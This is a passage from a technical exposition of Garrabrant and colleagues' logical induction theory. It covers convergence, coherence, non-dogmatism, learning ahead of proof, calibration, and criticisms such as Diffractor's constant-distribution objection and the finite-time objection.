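The search can be very slow even in a small case. In the example with two traders, the price on day 10 had to be accurate to about a thousandth. For an order that involves ten sentences, a grid with steps of a thousandth contains about 10³⁰ price lists, and MarketMaker may have to check 1,024 combinations of truth values for each one. Budgeter adds more computation, because its formula for each copy of a trader has a term for every plausible combination of truth values.

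The order of the traders matters even more. If the list orders programs by length, about 10³⁰ programs come before a typical program of 100 bits. A trader of that length would join the firm only after about 10³⁰ days, and its weight would be 2 to the power of minus 10³⁰. Until it joins, the algorithm need not correct the mistakes it would profit from, unless an earlier trader can also exploit them.

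In the comments on Yuan's article, David Corfield argued that any account of mathematicians' confidence in conjectures should include their sense of analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if mathematicians follow some procedure in making creative leaps, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it too. The prices would then eventually have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. But a program that imitates a mathematician's judgement would surely be much longer than 100 bits, so the prices could take longer to reach that accuracy than any actual computation could run.

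Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute its prices for day n and how many days the prices take to settle. They suggest quantifying this trade-off as an open problem, though no program can compute the number of days in general.

"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with Solomonoff's universal predictor, which also cannot be run in practice. Solomonoff's idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is nevertheless common in statistics and machine learning, and the paper expresses the hope that its way of combining traders will also lead to useful methods. The existence proof gives little support for this hope, since it relies on an exhaustive search at every stage.

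### An implementation

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a code package written for a software engineer's guide to the theory, and it favors simplicity over efficiency. Its main function takes a trading algorithm and a sentence to treat as true from then on, and returns a list of prices.

The user therefore supplies the traders, so the program does not have to go through all possible ones. This makes the calculation feasible for small cases but removes the general guarantee, because the prices protect the reasoner only against those traders.

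The package's example makes two updates and prices up to three sentences:

| Sentence | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | 1 | 0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | 0 | 1 |

The third sentence, which combines "the sky is green" with "the world is round", appears only after the second update, at a price of 0. The prices after the first update are incoherent, because the first sentence implies the second. The algorithm does not check its prices for coherence, and it corrects an incoherent pair only when some trader in its pool has a rule that profits from it. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it has too few traders and, with only two updates, too short a run to test whether the prices are good.

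### Comparison with a mixture of experts

A common way to combine forecasts is to take a weighted average and shift the weights towards the forecasters who have done best. A prediction market does this when its traders follow the Kelly rule, which sizes each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) found that the price in such a market is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and that it changes as if by Bayes' theorem.

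For example, suppose one trader has $2 and gives an event probability 0.9, while another has $1 and gives it 0.3. The price is (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.7, the same as in the earlier example. If the event happens, the first trader's wealth grows to $2.57 and the second's falls to $0.43. If each trader gives the next event the same probability as before, its price will be 0.81. If the first event doesn't happen, they end up with $0.67 and $2.33, and the next price will be 0.43. Someone who started with probability 2/3 that the first trader's figures were right and 1/3 that the second's were, and updated by Bayes' theorem, would assign probabilities equal to these prices.

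Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as extending this approach to every sentence of a formal language. But their traders need not have any probabilities to average. For example, a trader can profit from a difference between the prices of φ and not-not-φ without assigning a probability to φ.

Suppose the firm has two traders. The first buys 0.7 − p shares of φ, where p is the price of φ. The second buys 1 − p − q shares each of φ and not-φ, where q is the price of not-φ. Demand for not-φ is zero only if p + q = 1. The second trader then buys nothing, so demand for φ is zero only if p = 0.7. MarketMaker's exact solution is therefore 0.7 for φ and 0.3 for not-φ. The 0.3 follows from the first trader's estimate for φ and the second trader's rule that the two prices should sum to 1, although neither trader estimates not-φ directly.

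Garrabrant and colleagues think one important reason the method works is that a trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge and ignore the rest, whereas each expert in Solomonoff's scheme predicts everything the reasoner will observe. To do this, a trader needs access to the prices that result from all the traders' orders, including its own. The algorithm therefore has to solve for the prices rather than simply compute an average.

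In a market of Kelly bettors, one who keeps winning comes to dominate the price. In TradingFirm, the weight of trader k falls as its possible losses grow and never exceeds 2⁻ᵏ, however much the trader has won. A successful trader gains more influence only if its own rule places larger orders as its winnings grow.

The guarantees also differ. Beygelzimer and colleagues score each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and show that the market's total score stays close to that of its best trader. This scoring requires every event to have an outcome, but the theory may never settle an independent sentence, so there may be no outcome by which to score its price. LIA's guarantee, which limits what each trader can win in the plausible worlds, also covers these sentences.

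## Convergence and coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the theory Γ is consistent, the prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), … that a logical inductor gives each sentence φ converge to a limit probability P_∞(φ). The logical induction criterion does not directly require this convergence but implies it, even for independent sentences, which the deductive process never settles.

### Why prices converge

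If the prices of φ did not converge, they would fall below some level and rise above some higher level infinitely often. Suppose the levels are 0.4 and 0.6. A trader buys one share when the price is below 0.4, sells it when the price is above 0.6, and starts again. It gains at least 20 cents a cycle. If φ turns out to be false while the trader holds a share, it loses at most 40 cents on that share. After m complete cycles it is therefore at least 0.2m − 0.4 dollars ahead in every world, so it exploits the prices.

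This trader's orders jump at 0.4 and 0.6, which the definition does not allow. Garrabrant and colleagues use a continuous version. With these thresholds, it starts buying when the price falls to 0.45 and holds a full share by 0.4. It starts selling when the price rises to 0.55 and has sold everything by 0.6. If it holds h shares and the price is 0.42, it buys 0.6(1 − h) more, because 0.42 is three fifths of the way from 0.45 to 0.4. It gains at least 10 cents a cycle instead of 20, and never risks more than 50 cents. Its formula for day n must refer to the prices on every earlier day to keep track of h, but a program can still write the formula in polynomial time.

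The trader must also limit how many shares it holds. Suppose another trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares and then with 1,000. It earns $22 on the first two batches and then spends $400 on the third, so it could lose $378 overall if φ turned out to be false. It profits on every batch, but its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the prices.

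The trader in the proof buys below 0.4 and sells above 0.6, even if the price later goes to 0.9. It therefore doesn't need to identify the price's high point, which people sometimes object is impossible. Nor does it have to predict when the next rise will come, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. If the price never rises again, the trader is left with one share and a small possible loss.

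For every sentence and every pair of levels, there is a trader with those levels in its program, so nobody has to know the right ones in advance. The criterion rules out exploitation by any of these traders, so the price cannot cross between any two levels infinitely often and must converge. Joseph Doob's convergence theorem for martingales, which are random processes with an expected change of zero, also relies on counting such crossings.

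### The limit probabilities are coherent

A complete consistent extension of Γ is a consistent set of sentences that contains all of Γ's theorems and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. For example, some complete consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic contain "Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction", and others contain its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit probabilities define a probability distribution over these extensions. P_∞(φ) is the total probability of the extensions that contain φ.

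By a theorem of Gaifman's, it is enough to check three conditions:

1. If Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
2. If Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0.
3. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

If any of these failed, some trader could exploit the prices. Suppose Γ proves φ but its price converges to 0.9. Once φ is true in every plausible world and the price is close to 0.9, a trader can buy a share every day and gain about 10 cents each time. If Γ refutes φ but the price stays above 0, a trader can sell a share every day instead.

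For the third condition, suppose the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" converge to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. Every day, a trader sells one share of "φ or ψ" and buys one share each of φ and ψ. Once the deductive process has ruled out φ and ψ both being true, the two shares bought are together worth exactly as much in every plausible world as the one sold, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day.

In each case there is a day after which the prices stay close to their limits and the deductive process has ruled out the relevant worlds. Some trader has that day's number written into its program, so it doesn't have to compute when to start.

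It follows that if φ implies ψ, then P_∞(φ) is at most P_∞(ψ), even when both are independent of the axioms. The limit probabilities satisfy the requirement of logical omniscience in ordinary probability theory. But the reasoner only approaches them, so she doesn't have to be logically omniscient on any particular day.

### Independent sentences

Coherence alone allows an independent sentence to have probability 0 or 1. For example, a coherent distribution could put all its probability on a single complete extension of Γ, and so give every sentence probability 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues' non-dogmatism theorem rules this out. If Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0, and if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, so the limit probability of an independent sentence is strictly between 0 and 1.

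The first half follows from the earlier example of a trader that keeps buying shares of a sentence φ as its price falls towards 0. The trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, for less than $1 in total. If Γ does not refute φ, then on every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the prices. The other half follows from a trader that sells shares of φ as the price approaches $1.

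The theorem is a version of Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, under which a reasoner should assign probabilities 0 and 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths. A Bayesian who gives a claim probability 0 can never raise it by conditioning. A logical inductor can break the rule on a particular day and recover, because the theorem applies only to the limit.

The theorem also shows that P_∞ can differ from arithmetical truth. "Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction" means that no number encodes such a proof. Peano arithmetic can check each number separately, so every instance of the claim has limit probability 1. But the general claim is independent, so its limit probability is below 1. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore fails Gaifman's requirement for general claims.

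How close to 0 or 1 the limit can be depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a fixed programming language where no valid program is the beginning of another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every independent φ,

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

These are called Occam bounds because simpler sentences have a higher minimum probability. If one sentence needs a 20-bit program and another needs 30 bits, the minimum for the first is 1,024 times as high. The constant C depends on the inductor and the programming language but not on the sentence.

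The lower bound comes from considering a trader that divides at most $1 among all sentences, with an allowance of 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for φ. If the price of φ falls to a thousandth of its allowance, the trader can buy a thousand shares, which would be worth $1,000 if φ were true. If other unrefuted sentences fell to a millionth of their allowances, then a billionth, and so on, the trader's possible gains would have no limit. The trader can't compute κ(φ), but it can run more and more programs and spend each program's allowance when that program produces a sentence.

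Theories with infinitely many axioms need a separate argument, because each axiom can have a probability well above 0 while the whole theory has probability 0. If the axioms were independent and each had probability 1/2, the first ten would all hold with probability 1/1,024, and the probability would shrink towards 0 as more axioms were added. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with Γ, there is some ε > 0 such that, for every n, the limit probability that the first n axioms all hold is at least ε. In their example, a logical inductor that starts with pure logic and an uninterpreted symbol "∈" gives a positive limit probability to "∈" obeying all the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent.

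### No computable rate of convergence

Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence, a day after which the reasoner's price for that sentence would stay within 0.25 of its limit. The reasoner could then check the price on a later day and label the sentence "high" if the price is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. Every theorem would be labeled high and every refutable sentence low. Independent sentences could get either label.

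No program can sort every sentence of Peano arithmetic as high or low so that all theorems are high and all refutable sentences are low. For any such program, there is a sentence G that is true exactly when the program sorts G as low. If the program sorts G as low, its computation can be written out as a proof of G in Peano arithmetic, so G should be high. If the program sorts G as high, its computation can be written out as a refutation of G, so G should be low.

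Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, that no program can provide a rate even for theorems alone. Suppose that, for every theorem φ, the price stayed above 1 − ε after a computable day f(φ, ε). To find out whether an arbitrary sentence φ is a theorem, one could run two searches at once:

- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price is no more than 1 − 1/b.

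If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, its limit probability is below 1 by non-dogmatism. For example, if the limit is 0.8, the price is eventually always below 0.9, so the other search succeeds with b = 10. One search always finishes, so the program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of Γ. This is impossible if Γ contains enough arithmetic to describe computations.

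A program can nevertheless compute an upper bound on how many times LIA's price for a sentence swings between two levels. The continuous trader from the convergence proof gains at least 10 cents a cycle. If it were tenth on the algorithm's list, its winnings could not exceed $6,144, so the price could fall below 0.4 and then rise above 0.6 at most about 61,000 times after day 10. This does not limit the time between swings, so someone who has watched the price stay near 0.7 for a million days still cannot tell from the convergence theorem alone whether it will stay there.

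### Why the limit is not itself a logical inductor

A reasoner who published the limit probabilities P_∞ every day would not satisfy the criterion. One reason is that the definition requires the prices to be computable, and no program can compute P_∞. Diffractor argues in the forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that an efficiently computable trader could also exploit such a reasoner.

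Suppose the language can describe a series of coin tosses about which Γ has no axioms. Exactly one of the 2^m possible sequences of m tosses occurs, so coherent prices for the sequences add up to 1. At least one sequence must then cost no more than 2^(−m). For ten tosses, a dollar buys at least 1,024 shares of the cheapest sequence.

A trader goes through all the sequences in order of length. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and buys a dollar's worth of the next sequence. Because the prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time, so it never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheapest sequence of m tosses, its shares are worth at least 2^m dollars in the worlds where that sequence occurs, so its possible gains grow without limit as m increases.

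Diffractor's example for Peano arithmetic used statements about the consistency of increasingly strong theories. A commenter pointed out that these statements can't take every combination of truth values, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies the consistency of a weaker one. The commenter suggested replacing the statements with a tree of self-referential sentences, which would repair the argument.

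When prices change, the trader may have to sell shares for less than it paid. These losses can add up without limit, so the trader may fail to exploit a logical inductor even though the inductor's prices converge to P_∞.

Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong, because it restricts both the limit and how prices approach it. The coin example supports this. If the reasoner knows only that the coin is fair, 2^(−m) seems the right price for every sequence of m tosses, and she has no reason to change it. The trader is then making fair bets at longer and longer odds, yet this counts as exploitation under the criterion.

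The post proposes two ways to weaken the definition. One is to count a trader's unbounded gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. In the post's example, the trader makes unbounded gains in a world where the tosses follow an infinite sequence that no program can list. A sequence that a program could list would not work, because its price would stay above some fixed minimum. Perhaps a reasoner does not need to protect herself against a world that nobody could describe.

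This proposal depends on how one assigns probabilities to worlds. If one used the reasoner's own limit probabilities, the proof of non-dogmatism would fail. The trader in that proof gains only in worlds where φ is true, and a reasoner whose price for φ converges to 0 gives those worlds probability 0. The weaker criterion would need a separate probability assignment that gives every consistent sentence a positive probability.

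The other proposal requires the trader's worth to tend to infinity in some world. This rules out the coin trader, whose worth is usually −$1 and only occasionally jumps to a large amount. But the same commenter sketched a trader that would exploit constant prices under this definition too. It chooses sentences φ_1, φ_2, … so that the conjunction of the first n has probability at most 2^(−n), and spends 2^(−n) dollars on that conjunction. Each purchase buys at least one share, so if all the sentences are true, the trader's worth keeps growing after a total outlay of $1. If a conjunction is too expensive, the trader can sell its shares for what it paid and choose another sentence. The commenter did not work out the details of making these trades continuous.

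In a later forum discussion of the result, Abram Demski said that it puzzled him but that he did not think it seriously damaged the theory. He described a weaker criterion, "weak logical induction", that allows constant prices, and a related theorem for which he gave Sam Eisenstat most of the credit. As he recalled it, the theorem says that if a single method for turning the deductive process's output into prices satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also satisfies the original one. The only new methods the weaker criterion would then admit are those designed for a particular deductive process, with knowledge of its theorems built in.

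If the theorem is correct, the objection has little force against a general method of reasoning such as LIA, which works with any deductive process. The objection would still show that the original criterion is too strict as a test of a single series of prices. Demski warned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and later said he had not written it up.

The convergence and coherence theorems do not depend on how this dispute ends. The traders in their proofs make gains that tend to infinity in every plausible world, so they would exploit the prices under either of Diffractor's proposed definitions.

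### Results on computable inductive logics

A theorem in the 2026 paper by Mercier and colleagues also applies to the limit probabilities, although they do not discuss logical induction. They show that no program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities that makes every theorem of Peano arithmetic certain, and that no program can approximate all the probabilities in such an assignment from below, by producing lower bounds that rise to the correct values. If a program could do this, subtracting its lower bounds for P(not-φ) from 1 would give upper bounds for P(φ). The program could then run until the upper and lower bounds for P(φ) were close enough, which would make the probabilities computable. The same argument rules out approximation from above.

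Garrabrant and colleagues noted in 2016 that no program can approximate P_∞ from below, although a program can compute prices that converge to it.

Mercier and colleagues also construct coherent probabilities that a program can compute in the limit. To build a complete extension, they go through the sentences in order and add each one or its negation, as in their impossibility proof, but here the list only has to stay consistent with Peano arithmetic. They then take a weighted average of several extensions that disagree about some empirical claims. The average is coherent, but it uses only finitely many extensions, so some independent sentences are false in all of them and have probability 0. The limit of a logical inductor is also coherent and computable in the limit, and it satisfies non-dogmatism.

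They nevertheless regard probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit as useless to finite reasoners. Scientists often rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually have some idea of how quickly the errors shrink as the sample grows, and probabilities computable only in the limit come with no such guarantee. This criticism applies fully to P_∞, since a logical inductor has no computable rate of convergence.

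A program can compute the prices on a particular day exactly. These prices avoid the impossibility theorem because they don't have to be coherent or give every theorem probability 1. Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define computable probabilities that learn logical facts without being omniscient, and suggest starting from a condition like Garber's. A logical inductor is one possible answer, if a sequence of price lists is acceptable in place of a single set of probabilities. How useful it is depends on how accurate its prices are before the deductive process proves or disproves the sentences being priced.

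## Learning ahead of proof

Convergence is a weak guarantee. A reasoner can assign every sentence probability 0.5 until the deductive process proves or disproves it, and her probabilities will still converge. To require more of her, Garrabrant and colleagues consider sequences of sentences and examine the probability she assigns to the nth sentence on day n, which may be long before it is proved.

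### Sequences of theorems

Let prg be a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and let φ_n be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Suppose the theory Γ cannot prove that φ_n holds for every n. It can still prove each individual φ_n, because a record of prg running on input n is a proof of what it outputs. Writing φ_n down takes almost no time, even if running prg(n) would take centuries. The sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence, meaning that some program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n.

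The provability induction theorem shows that if Γ proves every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence φ_1, φ_2, …, then P_n(φ_n), the probability assigned to φ_n on day n, converges to 1. If Γ refutes every sentence in the sequence, P_n(φ_n) converges to 0.

The length of the proofs doesn't matter. Suppose the deductive process proves φ_1 on day 1, φ_2 on day 10, φ_3 on day 100 and so on. It doesn't prove φ_10 until day one billion, but a reasoner who had already learned the pattern would be nearly sure of it on day 10.

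To see why the theorem holds, suppose P_n(φ_n) fell below 0.9 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share of φ_n on such a day, wait until φ_n is true in every plausible world, and then repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk, so it would exploit the prices. The full proof replaces this trader with a continuous one.

The trader does not need to know why the sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the sequence to the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next formula even if he was far from being able to prove it.

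The choice of day n for the nth sentence does not matter either. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is efficiently computable, so is φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, …, and the theorem applies to that sequence too. The reasoner therefore learns to assign the correct probability to the sentence in position n² by day n. A further theorem, persistence of knowledge, shows that she keeps what she has learned. If the limit probabilities of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern, the probability she assigns to φ_n stays close to that pattern on every day from n onwards, with an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

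Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. But if a polynomial-time program lists programs that all stop, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth program stops" goes to 1. If the listed programs all run forever, Γ may not prove that a given one does, and non-dogmatism then keeps the limit probability that it stops above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, even so, the price on day n of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" goes to 0 for any computable function f, because running the program for that long would refute the claim.

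A program can search Peano arithmetic for a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that the program will find none in its first f(n) steps, however fast f grows. But her probability that it will never find one stays below 1.

### Preemptive learning

In many sequences some sentences are true and others false, and nobody has a fast way to tell which. Provability induction doesn't apply to these. A theorem called preemptive learning covers any efficiently computable sequence, whatever the truth values:

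lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n)).

The expression in brackets is the highest level that the price of φ_n reaches or approaches from day n onwards. The lim inf of a sequence is the highest level that the sequence eventually stays above, to within any small margin. So if every sentence late in the sequence will at some time reach a price of at least 0.6, its price on day n is already at least about 0.6. A matching equation covers prices that will fall.

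If the equation failed, a trader could buy shares of φ_n while the price was low and sell them after the inevitable rise. Once it has sold its shares, it keeps the profit whether or not φ_n is true. But it must limit how much money it has tied up at once. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $1 every day and gets $2 back for the purchase of day n on day 4n. By day 100 it has spent $100 and received $50, and by day 1,000 it is $500 down. Each investment doubles its money, yet the trader's possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the prices. The proof therefore scales the purchases down so that the total stake in unfinished investments never exceeds a fixed amount.

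The preemptive learning theorem concerns when the reasoner reaches a price, not how accurate that price is. If she were going to settle on an unreasonable price for each sentence while waiting for its proof, the theorem would show only that she adopts that price early. Other theorems limit how unreasonable her prices can be.

### Relations between sentences

Provability induction gives "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" a price near 1, but it does not constrain the individual prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2". The reasoner may have no idea which is true, but she can still learn that exactly one is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three prices on day n goes to 1 as n grows. If the sum were above 1.1 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each for more than $1.10. Once the deductive process had ruled out every other combination, the trader would owe exactly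 $1 and could sell another set.

The general result is about linear combinations of sentences,

A_n = c + a_1φ_1 + … + a_kφ_k,

where each sentence counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sentences and the coefficients may change from day to day, and the coefficients may depend continuously on the prices, but their total size must stay bounded. If A_n is at least b in every world consistent with Γ, then its value at the prices of day n is at least b, minus an error that shrinks to 0.

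For example, if φ_n always implies ψ_n, then ψ_n − φ_n is never negative, so the reasoner learns to price ψ_n at least as high as φ_n, apart from a shrinking error. Or suppose that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. The prices in each group must eventually add up to about 3, so each might be 3/7. If the deductive process then refutes one of the seven, the average price of the other six has to rise to about 1/2. This makes the reasoner approximately coherent on particular days, which coherence in the limit does not guarantee.

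These results bear on an argument by nostalgebraist (2017), a blogger who criticised the view that Bayesian probability is the single correct method of inference. Anyone who compares "California will be a US state in 2100" with "the US will exist in 2100" can see that the first implies the second. But nobody knows all such implications, so nobody can assign probabilities that respect them all. A commenter suggested starting with both claims at 98 per cent, treating them as independent, and ruling out the impossible combination after noticing it. This changes the probability of the first claim to 97.96 per cent and the second to 99.96 per cent.

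In reply, nostalgebraist tried the method on longer chains in which each claim implies the next and every claim starts at a probability of 0.7. Learning only these implications raises the probability of the last claim to 0.95 in a chain of three, 0.99 in a chain of five and 0.99988 in a chain of ten.

A logical inductor need not behave like this. The theorem on linear combinations only requires that prices do not fall along the chain, apart from a shrinking error, and a chain of ten claims all priced at 0.7 meets this requirement. If the inductor did price the last claim in chain after chain at 0.99988, and the deductive process kept refuting a tenth of these last claims, a trader could profit by selling them.

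Even so, nostalgebraist said he did not think logical inductors fix the problem. One reason to agree with him is that a logical inductor learns a relation only eventually, and only if a polynomial-time program can list its instances. On any particular day, it may still assign a higher probability to the claim about California than to the claim about the US.

### Calibration and bias

If the reasoner is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the many sentences she prices at about 0.8 are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that Γ either proves or refutes. Their result concerns the days on which the price of φ_n is between a and b, with days near the edges of that range counted only in part. If the total count is infinite and the proportion of true sentences among those days converges, it converges to a value between a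 and b.

The proportion may not converge, even if her prices are sensible. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster is equivalent to the claim that a particular far-off digit of π is even, and each cluster uses a different digit. If she can't predict these digits, she should price every sentence at 0.5. But by the end of each cluster, that cluster makes up about nine tenths of all the sentences, so the proportion of true sentences is about 90 per cent or more after a true cluster and about 10 per cent or less after a false one. For such sequences the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning arbitrarily close to the range from a to b.

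Calibration is also easy to fake. If only 70 per cent of a forecaster's "80 per cent" claims come true, she can improve her record by giving some certain truths a probability of 80 per cent. A stricter test lets someone else choose which forecasts to check. Let a weighting give each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. A polynomial-time program must be able to write the formula for the weight, which may depend continuously on the prices up to that day, and the weights must add up to infinity. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner's average bias up to day n is then

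B_n = Σ w_i(P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. For every such weighting, B_n comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges at all, it converges to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee that the bias converges to 0 only when the answers arrive in time. They use a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n) and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose f is strictly increasing and the weighting selects only days f(1), f(2), f(3), …. If a program can decide the sentence for day f(n) within a number of steps proportional to f(n+1), then the bias B_n converges to 0. For example, if the selected days are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the program must be able to decide the sentence for day 100 within on the order of 1,000 steps.

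This matters even for a simple betting strategy. Suppose the selected sentences cost 0.5 but 60 per cent of them are true. A trader starts with $1, and each time it buys a number of shares equal to a tenth of its current worth. Its worth rises by 5 per cent if the sentence is true and falls by 5 per cent if it is false, so six successes in ten bets leave it about 9 per cent richer. It can never lose more than its original dollar, and over time its worth grows without limit. But the size of each bet depends on its current worth, so it needs the results of its earlier bets. In a large cluster, it might have to bet on a thousand sentences before learning the answer to any of them, and all those bets would win or lose together.

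### Pseudorandom sequences and the digits of π

The digits of π are fixed, but they look random to someone who can't compute them in time. Garrabrant and colleagues define this relative to the reasoner's prices. A sequence of sentences that Γ proves or refutes is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every weighting of the kind used to test for bias,

Σ w_i t_i / Σ w_i → p.

No such rule can select sentences whose long-run frequency of truths differs from p. If the sequence is also efficiently computable, P_n(φ_n) provably converges to p.

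Let φ_n be the claim that the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7, and suppose that this sequence of claims is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10. If the price of φ_n were below 0.09 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time. Since the sequence is pseudorandom, a tenth of these shares would pay out $1 in the long run, so for every 1,000 shares the trader would spend less than $90 and collect about $100. If the price were above 0.11 infinitely often, another trader could profit by selling.

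The trader in the proof must also change its orders continuously with the price and limit its risk. It places a full order when the price is below 0.09, then shrinks the order as the price rises, reaching zero at 0.095. It never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. After enough purchases, the proportion of shares that pay out is at least 0.0975, so the trader gains at least a quarter of a cent per share, minus at most $1 for the unsettled bets. Its gains therefore grow without limit as it buys more shares.

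Whether traders can predict a digit of π depends on its position. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so on day n a trader can find out whether it is a 7 and bet accordingly. The sequence "the nth digit of π is a 7" is therefore not pseudorandom, and the price of its nth sentence on day n must approach 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 when it is not. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit in position Ack(n, n) in their formal example, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than 2ⁿ.

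Even for these distant digits, the result is conditional. It is widely believed but unproved that a tenth of the digits of π are sevens, and the theorem requires something stronger, that the frequency is a tenth in every selection a permitted weighting can make. If someone found a fast rule for picking positions where sevens appear 30 per cent of the time, a trader could use it, and the prices at those positions could not stay at 0.1. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable in this sense, and shows that the reasoner then eventually gives the right probability and does not see patterns that aren't there.

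Provability induction is the special case where every sentence is true, because then the frequency is 1 in every selection. The clusters do not meet the definition, because the frequency of truths in the whole sequence never converges. A stronger version of the theorem covers them by using only patient weightings, which place a bounded total weight on the days between n and some later day f(n). With a suitable f, such a weighting can't put much weight on a single cluster before its answer is known. If the frequency of truths is 1/2 under all such weightings, the prices converge to 0.5, even though a naive check of the reasoner's record would make her look badly calibrated.

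### The finite-time objection

All these theorems concern what happens eventually. The prices are good after some day N, but N may be later than anyone will ever run the program. The criterion allows any prices on finitely many days, so the prices before day N can be arbitrary. A critic can object that the theorems therefore give no support to any probability that a reasoner has actually computed.

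The algorithm's early prices support this objection. On day 1 TradingFirm contains only one trader, the first program on its list, and MarketMaker gives a price of 0 to every sentence that program does not trade in, which could include "1 + 1 = 2". Listing the programs in a different order would give different early prices, and the theory does not determine the order.

The objection is especially serious for single conjectures. Theorems about sequences do not determine how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise a reasoner's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest relating a sentence to many sequences at once. For example, "prg(32) = 17" belongs to the sequences "prg(n) = 17" and "prg(32) = n". They also relate its probability to the sequence "prg(n) > n". They hope the reasoner will have learned such patterns before she can run prg(32). But each theorem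 allows finitely many exceptions, and this sentence may be one of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this. They call their algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty, and in their 2017 paper they list "poor convergence bounds" among the algorithm's drawbacks.

One reply is that no program can compute N for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems. These sequences include the constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … for each theorem φ, so such a program could compute how long the price of any single theorem takes to come within ε of 1, which no program can do. This explains why there is no general formula for N, but it gives no reason to trust the prices on a particular day.

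A more promising reply is that the algorithm limits each trader's winnings. In the earlier example, the tenth trader could gain 10 cents at most 61,440 times. When answers arrive promptly, this limits how long a simple mistake can last.

The limit of 61,440 bets is almost no limit when answers arrive slowly. Suppose again that the deductive process proves φ_2 on day 10, φ_3 on day 100 and so on, and that a trader holds one share at a time. It buys φ_2 on day 2 and gets the result on day 10. It then buys φ_10, which is proved on day one billion. If it buys φ_1,000,000,000 that day, the result comes on a day whose number has a billion digits. The mistake could last far longer than that, because the limit allows thousands more bets.

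Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader could exploit the same mistake faster. But by day one billion the deductive process has proved only ten of these sentences, so any trader that learns from proofs has had little evidence. Another trader might happen to buy the whole sequence from the start and correct the prices sooner, but the theorems do not guarantee this. The bound on winnings is therefore least useful when proofs are slow, which is when a reasoner most needs to learn ahead of them.

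One can also defend the theory as a standard for judging practical methods. In a similar dispute over Bayesianism, nostalgebraist argued that an optimality theorem does not help someone who cannot meet its conditions. A commenter replied that a theorem can be true and useful even if no one could follow it as a strategy. nostalgebraist accepted that Bayesian results might be useful indirectly, but thought this was weak praise because the same could be said of almost any mathematics.

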